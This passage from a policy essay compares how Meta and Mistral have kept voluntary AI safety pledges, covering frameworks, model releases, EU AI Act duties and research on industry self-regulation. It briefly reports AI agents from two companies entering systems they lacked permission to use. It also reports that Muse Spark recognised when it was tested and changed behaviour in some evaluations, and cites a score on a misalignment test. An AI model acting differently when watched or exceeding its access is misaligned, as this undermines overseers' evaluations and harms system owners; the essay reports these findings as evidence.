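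Mistral has stated no reason for signing, so its motive can only be inferred from the signature and the dates around it. These could reflect support for the code, a wish to please customers, or a judgement that the safety chapter would impose no duties on it for a while. The last explanation can be tested once Mistral releases a model whose training clearly used more than 10^25 operations, because staying in the code will then require it to send the AI Office a framework and a Model Report.

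## What the companies did when they released models

Meta released Llama 4 two months after publishing its first safety framework. Since then, it has kept its best models closed and opened some of the others. Mistral has released two flagship models in the same period, both with open weights.

| Model | Date | Weights | Severe-risk tests reported | Framework cited | Limits on EU use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
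| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Apparently not | No licence for people and companies based in the EU |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | Yes | None known |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | "The most severe risks", with a full report promised | Yes | None in the announcement |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Open | Unclear; the Future of Life Institute later gave Mistral an F for risk assessment | No public framework to cite | None known |
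| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Open after 23 days | Cyber | No public framework to cite | None known |

### Llama 4

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. In the model card, the document that describes a model for its users, Meta named chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the critical risks it had tested for. It concluded that Llama 4 was unlikely to enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It described its tests for chemical and biological weapons but gave no scores for them.

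The card doesn't seem to mention the Frontier AI Framework or place the models on its three-level scale. Meta presumably rated them moderate, since the framework allowed release only at that level.

Llama 4's use policy did not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the EU or companies based there. The restriction covered both Llama 4 models, but Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on them. It would be useless as a safety measure, because a criminal would simply download the models. It makes more sense as a way to limit Meta's legal exposure, and it fits the complaints about legal uncertainty that Meta was making in Brussels at the time.

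### Muse Spark and the first "high" rating

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day it published its rewritten framework. The model ran inside the company's assistant, Meta AI, and Meta did not offer it for download. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had evaluated the model extensively under the updated framework before deployment.

The evidence came later. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch. (The EU code lets signatories file a Model Report up to 15 business days late in some circumstances. Meta, which hadn't signed, took 14.)

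The Muse Spark document is much fuller than the Llama 4 card. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would materially help somebody carry out one of the framework's chemical or biological scenarios, so it rated the model high risk in that field. It then added safeguards. The model refuses dangerous requests, and Meta's systems look for people who keep trying and for suspicious patterns over time. The deployed system refused 98% of one set of dangerous biology questions, compared with 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. With the safeguards in place, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model.

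This is the best evidence that the framework affects what Meta does, because Meta recorded an unwelcome result under its own rules and described its response. Meta also used outside testers. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model solved four of six hard hacking challenges at least once but could not complete an attack from start to finish. This fits the moderate rating Meta gave the model for cybersecurity.

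Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Muse Spark more often recognised that it was being tested than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta followed up and found signs of changed behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities.

The other is a score of 47.7% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents, where lower is better. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example limit for what appears to be the same test. Meta published that limit on the day of the launch, when it probably already had the result. It may have had good reasons for choosing 50%, but a limit can't do much to restrain a company that sets it after seeing the score.

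The next version did far better on that test, at 1.1%, but Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity either, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026). The model's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had risen from 65% to 93%. Meta was also opening the model to outside developers through an API, which lets their software call the model on Meta's servers. It adapted its safeguards for this, including long-term monitoring of what users did, and again lowered the rating to moderate.

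### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Meta had rated the model's predecessor high risk in two fields before safeguards were applied.

With the weights public, Meta lost the monitoring it had relied on for 1.1, and users could train the refusals away. So how did the model get down to moderate? There are three possibilities:

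- Meta found a way to make the safeguards hold even when an attacker retrains the model. That would be an important result, and other developers of open models would want to copy it.
- The dangerous knowledge was never in this version, or Meta removed it, so that an attacker who strips out the refusals gains little.
- Meta judged that version 1.2 was only a moderate risk to begin with. That would need explaining, given its ratings for 1.1 three months earlier.

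Meta says in the announcement that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". No such report could be found as of 5 December, seven weeks later.

Meta took less than three weeks to publish its report on the first Muse Spark. The delay mattered less for that model because Meta could have restricted it the same day if an outside scientist had found a serious mistake in the report. With Muse Spark Open, Meta can only publish a correction. Meta has to finish its own assessment before releasing any model, but the main benefit of publishing the assessment is that other people can find mistakes in it, and for an open model they need to do so before the release.

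The results of two tests promised in the April framework should show which of the three explanations is right. One test attacks the safeguards by retraining the model, and the other estimates the most capability that anyone could get out of it.

### Why some models stayed closed

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model derived from Muse Spark. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. On 2 September Meta launched a larger model, Muse Spark 1.3. It had not decided whether to publish that model's weights, but still planned to publish those of version 1.2 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 12 October Meta launched a more capable model, available through its API and to subscribers of its coding tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights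 of Muse Spark 1.2.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance. That describes a model's rank among Meta's products, whereas the framework concerns how dangerous a model is. If the framework decided what stayed closed, a model would stay closed for as long as it was dangerous, whatever else Meta had to sell, while a commercial policy would keep the best model closed only until a better one replaced it.

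The dates fit the commercial policy better. Meta now charges for access to its models, which it hardly did in the Llama years, so it has an obvious reason not to give away its newest one. It also released Muse Spark Open under a licence with "limited commercial terms", so some businesses will presumably have to pay.

I wouldn't rule out the framework, though. The two explanations are hard to separate because the most advanced model is usually also the most dangerous, and the additional safety training must have taken time. Meta rated the first Muse Spark high risk before safeguards and relied partly on monitoring, which is a good safety reason not to publish the weights. But Meta doesn't seem to have given this as its reason for keeping the model closed.

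Kitson adds a third explanation, that open release takes advantage of the AI Act's exemption for open-source models. This is plausible for Muse Glimmer, which has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify, because of its commercial terms and because the exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models.

### Mistral Large 3

Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025, also under the Apache 2.0 licence. It has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and Mistral trained it on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to The Decoder. Mistral promised buyers "frontier performance" and results on par with closed models.

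Mistral's legal pages list Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and do not mention systemic risk. If that classification is right, the EU code's safety chapter did not apply to the model, and Mistral did not have to give the AI Office a framework or a Model Report when it released the weights.

The hardware makes this believable. An H200 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a large training run might achieve a third of that. Three thousand chips would then do about 10^18 operations a second and take nearly four months to reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and Mistral could easily have stopped training before then.

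### Testing Large 4 before the weights went out

Large 4 is a bigger model, and Mistral was more careful with it. The company held back the weights for 23 days while security firms, partners and state authorities tested the model. Mistral gave them a less moderated version, which is the right one to test if attackers are going to remove the refusals.

There are two gaps in this. The first is that Mistral kept training the model for three weeks during the test, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral published the improved model's weights on 29 October. It isn't clear how much of the outside testing covered that version and how much covered the weaker one from 6 October.

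The second is what the testers were looking for. The consulting firm Booz Allen, one of the testers Mistral quotes, reports how well the model finds flaws in source code and how little it costs to run. This helps a customer decide whether to buy it. Someone deciding whether to release the weights would want to know how much the model helps an attacker who doesn't have Booz Allen's staff. The state authorities may have studied that, but none of their findings are public.

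Mistral did publish scores.

| Measure | Mistral Large 4 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing and patching a real software flaw (preview) | 82% | Highest of any model; several leading closed models refuse the task |
| Cybench hacking exercises (preview) | 93% | Muse Spark 1.1: 93% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (final version) | 51% | Two Chinese models: 56% and 57% |
| Refusal of malicious hacking requests (final version) | 96.6% | Kimi K3: 94%; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 51% |

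The refusal rate is the best that Mistral measured among open models, which is good news for anyone who uses the model as Mistral supplies it. It is much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the weights. Mistral had already made a version with reduced moderation for its partners. It also advertises Large 4 to organisations that want to do security work "under their own policies", without being blocked by a provider's refusals. The pitch is reasonable because defenders need to reproduce flaws to fix them, but anyone else who downloads the model gets the same freedom.

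A refusal rate for hacking requests also doesn't measure the risks from chemical and biological weapons, which both Meta's framework and the EU code cover. Mistral still has no public framework that sets out which results in those areas would have stopped the release, and no published summary of a Model Report for Large 4 has been found.

A defender of Mistral could answer that withholding Large 4 would have achieved little, because at least one of the two models ahead of it on the Cyber Index, DeepSeek's, already has open weights. I find this fairly persuasive for cybersecurity. However, it is the same reasoning that Meta built into its first framework with the word "uniquely", and Mistral hasn't set it out where an outsider could check it.

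### Does the "not frontier" defence survive?

Mistral's Large 4 is not a frontier model if "frontier" means level with the best models across the board. Mistral published blind comparisons in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's coding answers to Large 4's in 78% of cases.

In cybersecurity, the defence fails because of what Mistral itself reported. Mistral wrote that the preview version ranked among the top five models in the world on the Cyber Index and scored higher than any other model at reproducing and patching flaws. The second result overstates the model's relative ability, because some rivals scored near zero by refusing to take part. But the Seoul definition covers models that match the capabilities "present in the most advanced models", and a top-five place in a field that nearly every framework covers seems to meet it.

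Mistral's Large 4 scored 93% on Cybench, level with Muse Spark 1.1, for which Meta could not rule out a high rating in cybersecurity. Mistral may have allowed its model more attempts than Meta did, and Meta didn't base its rating on one benchmark. Still, under Meta's framework, a score like that would very probably have led to harder tests before any release.

Whether the EU code's safety chapter applied to Large 4 is a separate question, because the Act counts computation. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each capable of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At a third of full speed:

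3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.2 × 10^18 operations a second

The cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about 37 days, or about two months at a fifth of full speed. Mistral hasn't said how long the training lasted, but companies commonly spend months on models of this size, so Large 4 is more likely than not a systemic-risk model. If so, Mistral should have given the AI Office a safety framework before the launch and a Model Report at or soon after it. A legal page classifies Large 3, but no equivalent page has been found for Large 4.

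### The AI Office since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed them to Euractiv but did not say which companies had received one (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

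TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post and not a strong source, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. It adds that the copyright questions went mainly to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had published no summary of their training data. Only about 26 companies were in the first group to sign the EU code, so some recipients were probably non-signatories. Meta is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess.

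The Commission took a harder tone after incidents over the summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into systems they had no permission to use. On 11 September a spokesman told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission questioned both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

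OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies publicly known to have faced questions of this kind, have both signed the code, even though the Commission promised closer scrutiny of companies that refused. This doesn't mean that signing led to the questions. Both companies had incidents, and an authority with limited staff focuses on incidents. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has treated Meta more harshly or more gently than Mistral.

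It is also unclear whether either company has notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model. Article 52 of the Act requires providers to do so within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, and requires the Commission to publish a list of such models.

### The duty that outsiders can check

The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it signed the code. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness (AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*).

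| | Meta (did not sign) | Mistral (signed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries graded | 3 | 5 |
| Transparency | C | C |
| Usefulness | D+ | C |
| Models with a missing summary | 0 | 2 |

Signing the code has made very little visible difference on this duty. Mistral's summaries are slightly better, but Meta's record is slightly more complete. AIAL's preliminary list of missing summaries includes more than a dozen models from Google, another signatory. Neither Muse Spark Open nor Large 4 appears on any of AIAL's lists, though Meta may regard its summary for Muse Spark as covering the open version too.

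The power to fine may have made more of a difference. A week after Mistral released Large 3 and several smaller models, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that it could find no meaningful training summary for them. The duty to publish one had applied for four months, and Mistral had already signed the code. Mistral last updated its summary for one of the smaller models on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start issuing fines (AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026)). Meta last updated its summary for Muse Spark on 8 July (AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026)). Earlier versions of both summaries may have existed, so the timing is only suggestive.

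### What confidential filings may hide

How the companies released their models is good evidence about the Seoul commitments, because they promised to publish. It is much poorer evidence about the EU code, under which companies send their reports to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may have sent the office a careful Model Report on Large 4 that included biological tests and the findings of those state authorities, or it may have sent nothing.

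More enforcement won't necessarily make much of this public. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under a draft procedure from October 2026, even a company under investigation would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. The public is unlikely to see more than the company would.

A cancelled release would be the most informative event. OpenAI cancelled one in September 2026 because the model had failed the company's safety standards, and outsiders learned more about those standards than they would have from another successful launch. Neither Meta nor Mistral is known to have done the same, though either may have stopped a model before outsiders knew it existed.

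## What research on other voluntary pledges shows

Companies in other industries have made voluntary pledges for decades, long enough for researchers to study the results. Much of the best work concerns American factories, many of which have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so outsiders can compare what a company promised with what its plants released. Researchers offer three explanations for why companies keep voluntary pledges.

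### Pledges as clubs

In *Green Clubs*, the political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2013) treat a voluntary programme as a club. Members mainly have to follow its rules, for example by polluting less than the law allows. In return they can use the club's name, which is more convincing than a company's own assurances. This is valuable because customers, investors and regulators often want to favour responsible companies but can't tell which ones they are.

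A company may be tempted to join a voluntary program for the reputation and skip the work. Potoski and Prakash call this shirking, and list outside audits, disclosure and sanctions as three "swords" against it. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they separate the decision to join from the later decision to comply, which probably depends on whether the program monitors its members.

The main success story is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified American facilities with about 3,560 uncertified ones. After allowing for past compliance and the choice to join, they estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of air-pollution rules by about 8 percentage points, or nearly two months over two years. The average facility was in breach 11% of the time,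 so this is a large effect. Because the standard has no obvious way to punish members, Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits caused the improvement, though they had no direct evidence of this.

On this account, a signatory keeps its pledge if someone checks and someone it cares about rewards it for doing so. The reward can be merely avoiding a penalty, because investors may punish a company for not signing but give it no credit for signing.

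### Pledges as costless signals

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a gloomier possibility. If nobody checks whether members comply, joining takes almost no effort, and companies with poor records have the most to gain because membership makes them look like everyone else. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Such a member keeps only the commitments it would have met anyway, and may even make less effort than before once the pressure is off.

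*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI companies, including the Seoul signatories. These companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and when one weakens its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. The revisions can be hard to spot. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, records a case in which a developer removed a commitment to delete model weights. The developer had announced it was dropping a general class of commitments but did not mention that one.

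### Pledges made in expectation of law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that companies restrain themselves to prevent regulation. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so if companies clean up enough voluntarily, a law would add too little to be worth the campaign. In data on toxic chemicals, companies cut their releases more when membership of conservation groups rose, and the economists treated rising membership as a sign that regulation was more likely.

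A company that can't stop a law may still keep a pledge in order to prepare for it. It can do this in private, unlike a company trying to prevent a law, which has to be seen to act.

| Account | When a signatory keeps its pledge | What would count against the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Club | Somebody checks, and people it cares about reward members | Members shirk even when somebody monitors them |
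| Costless signal | Keeping it is cheap or convenient | A signatory bears a real cost that it could have avoided |
| Expected law | A law is likely, and the company hopes to prevent it or prepare for it | Effort doesn't change with the prospect of a law |

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and public opinion turned against the industry. Every member had to adopt more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets for reducing pollution and assessed its own progress, much as each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds and judges its own models. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association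 had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with what they expected from a facility of its size in its part of the industry.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members to begin with, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the simpler statistical model, members improved significantly more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, so King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) nevertheless list the study among those that found voluntary programmes counter-productive, which is a stronger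 conclusion than King and Lenox drew.

Later estimates, which correct for the fact that firms chose whether to join, are less favourable to the programme on pollution and more favourable on safety. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. One possible reason is that members kept the part of the promise that also served their own interests, since an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

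In 2005 the programme made outside certification compulsory, one of the enforcement measures that Potoski and Prakash recommend. It doesn't seem to have helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Perhaps the auditors were checking the wrong thing, since the original codes required management practices and not any particular level of emissions. A similar audit of an AI company could confirm that it has a safety framework without showing whether its models are safe.

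King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own inspection body, which one scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute has twice reported its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) draws the same contrast and suggests that self-regulation may need a regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that AI companies that set their own standards can't also supply the independent authority that verifies them. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the EU code is now backed by a regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

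### The White House commitments

The closest precedent for Seoul is a set of eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from 15 AI companies in 2023, including Meta. Apple joined in 2024, and Mistral never signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

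| Commitment | Average | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 0% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 50% |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 35% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 75% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% |
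| **All 30 indicators** | **53%** | **67%** |

Palantir, a data-analysis company, scores zero for weight security in the paper's text but full marks in its results table, so the average for that area depends on which score is correct. Weight security is the weakest area with either score. Meta's zero is less damning than it looks because the company was releasing its best model's weights publicly, but the commitment also covered unreleased weights, which Meta had too.

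Meta tied with Amazon for fifth place, behind OpenAI (83%), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It therefore gave better public evidence than most signatories that it had kept its commitments, which is all the study can measure. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence and scored badly. A company could also score well by doing very little. Meta got the point for protecting children for partnering with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

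The pattern of scores gives some support to the costless-signal account. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. However, the study didn't score companies that hadn't signed, or the signatories' conduct before they signed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their higher average would reflect which companies chose to sign first rather than the effect of signing.

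### Meta

A company that makes only promises that require little of it would sign at Seoul and refuse the EU code, as Meta did. This explanation also fits Meta's actions in April 2026, when it removed the instruction to stop at the critical risk level and didn't mention the change in its announcement. But it doesn't explain why Meta rated Muse Spark high risk under its own rules, added safeguards before release and then published the rating. Meta could have avoided this work by never publishing a framework, since eight other signatories didn't publish one and faced no penalty.

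The club account explains the framework better, especially if the relevant club is the Frontier Model Forum, which Meta joined the month it signed at Seoul. All six companies that belonged to the forum at the end of 2024 have published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 Seoul signatories. The forum's members also took the top six places in the White House study. They may care about one another's opinion or have more staff to write documents.

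Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is harder to explain with the club account, since the code has both a monitor and a public list of members. Nash found that government-run environmental programmes offering the largest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members, so a refusal is not odd in itself, but most of Meta's large rivals signed. A defender of the club account could say that being associated with the code was worth little to a company that earned most of its money from advertising. That is plausible, but somebody has to measure the reward independently. Otherwise, the account could fit any decision by assuming that the reward was large for companies that joined and small for those that didn't.

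The prospect of law best explains what Meta added to its framework in 2026 to match California's requirements. It may also help explain the first version, because in February 2025 Meta could still hope to prevent state laws, and a published framework is useful to a company that argues against regulating models. After California legislated, Meta softened its pledge to stop. The prospect of law could explain this too, since a company has less reason to promise more than the law requires when it can no longer prevent the law, but competition would explain it just as well. The prospect of law doesn't explain why a company preparing for the AI Act would refuse to sign the EU code, which was the easiest way to show that it complied.

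### Mistral

Mistral's Seoul pledge comes very close to a signal that places no burden on the company sending it. Mistral signed, published no framework, gave no public reason and suffered no visible consequence. Its signature on the EU code also fits this description if the safety chapter imposed no duties on it at first. Large 4 is a harder case because staying in the code requires more of a company once it has a systemic-risk model, as Mistral now probably does. Mistral had not publicly promised to hold back that model's weights for outside testing, so the delay in releasing them is better evidence of caution, or of a wish to impress security customers, than of any pledge influencing the company.

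On the club account, Mistral treated its signatures to the Seoul commitments and the EU code differently because they had different audiences. No customer is known to have asked Mistral for a Seoul framework, but people would have noticed if Europe's best-known AI developer had been missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

Regulators can reward members too. Potoski and Prakash cite a study of 33/50, a voluntary American programme for cutting toxic emissions. Its organisers promised participants no special treatment, but inspection rates still fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for everyone else. The Commission has openly told signatories of the EU code that it will focus on whether they follow it. All this explains why Mistral joined. Whether Mistral then complied matters more for the club account, and the AI Office has that information in its files.

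The third account can explain Mistral's behaviour only in the version about preparing for a law, because the EU had already agreed the text of the AI Act before the Seoul summit and Mistral could at best hope to delay it. A company preparing confidential documents for the AI Office had little reason to publish a framework as well. This would explain both the missing framework and the signature. It would also mean Mistral has a framework it hasn't shown to anyone except EU officials, and there is no public evidence of one.

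### Why two companies can't settle it

Meta and Mistral differ in size, home country, customers and exposure to American law, and each difference matters to at least one of the accounts. If Mistral had published a framework and Meta hadn't, a supporter of the club account would have pointed to Mistral's cautious European customers, and a supporter of the third account to the AI Act. A sceptic would have said that a short document takes a start-up little effort. If the accounts can explain the opposite result this easily, the actual result is weak evidence for any of them.

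These explanations can also all be partly true of the same company. Meta may have signed at Seoul because signing required little of it, published its framework because its peers were doing so, and revised it because of California law.

Nobody can observe what Meta would have done if it hadn't signed the Seoul commitments. Researchers usually address this problem by comparing many signatories with many similar companies that didn't sign, but even that is difficult. King and Lenox had data on about 1,500 firms, including ten years of compulsory emissions reports, and one of their main results still depended on which statistical model they used. The Seoul commitments have only 20 signatories and no equivalent of the emissions reports, and the signatories were probably more likely than other developers to have already planned to write a framework.

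The threat of regulation also complicates comparing Meta with Mistral on the EU code. In a review of its own voluntary programmes, the American environmental regulator, the EPA (2016), explains that every polluter faces this threat, including those that never join a programme, so participants and non-participants may behave alike even when the threat is effective. Meta's and Mistral's similar grades for describing their training data may therefore show only that the AI Act pushed both companies to do about the same.
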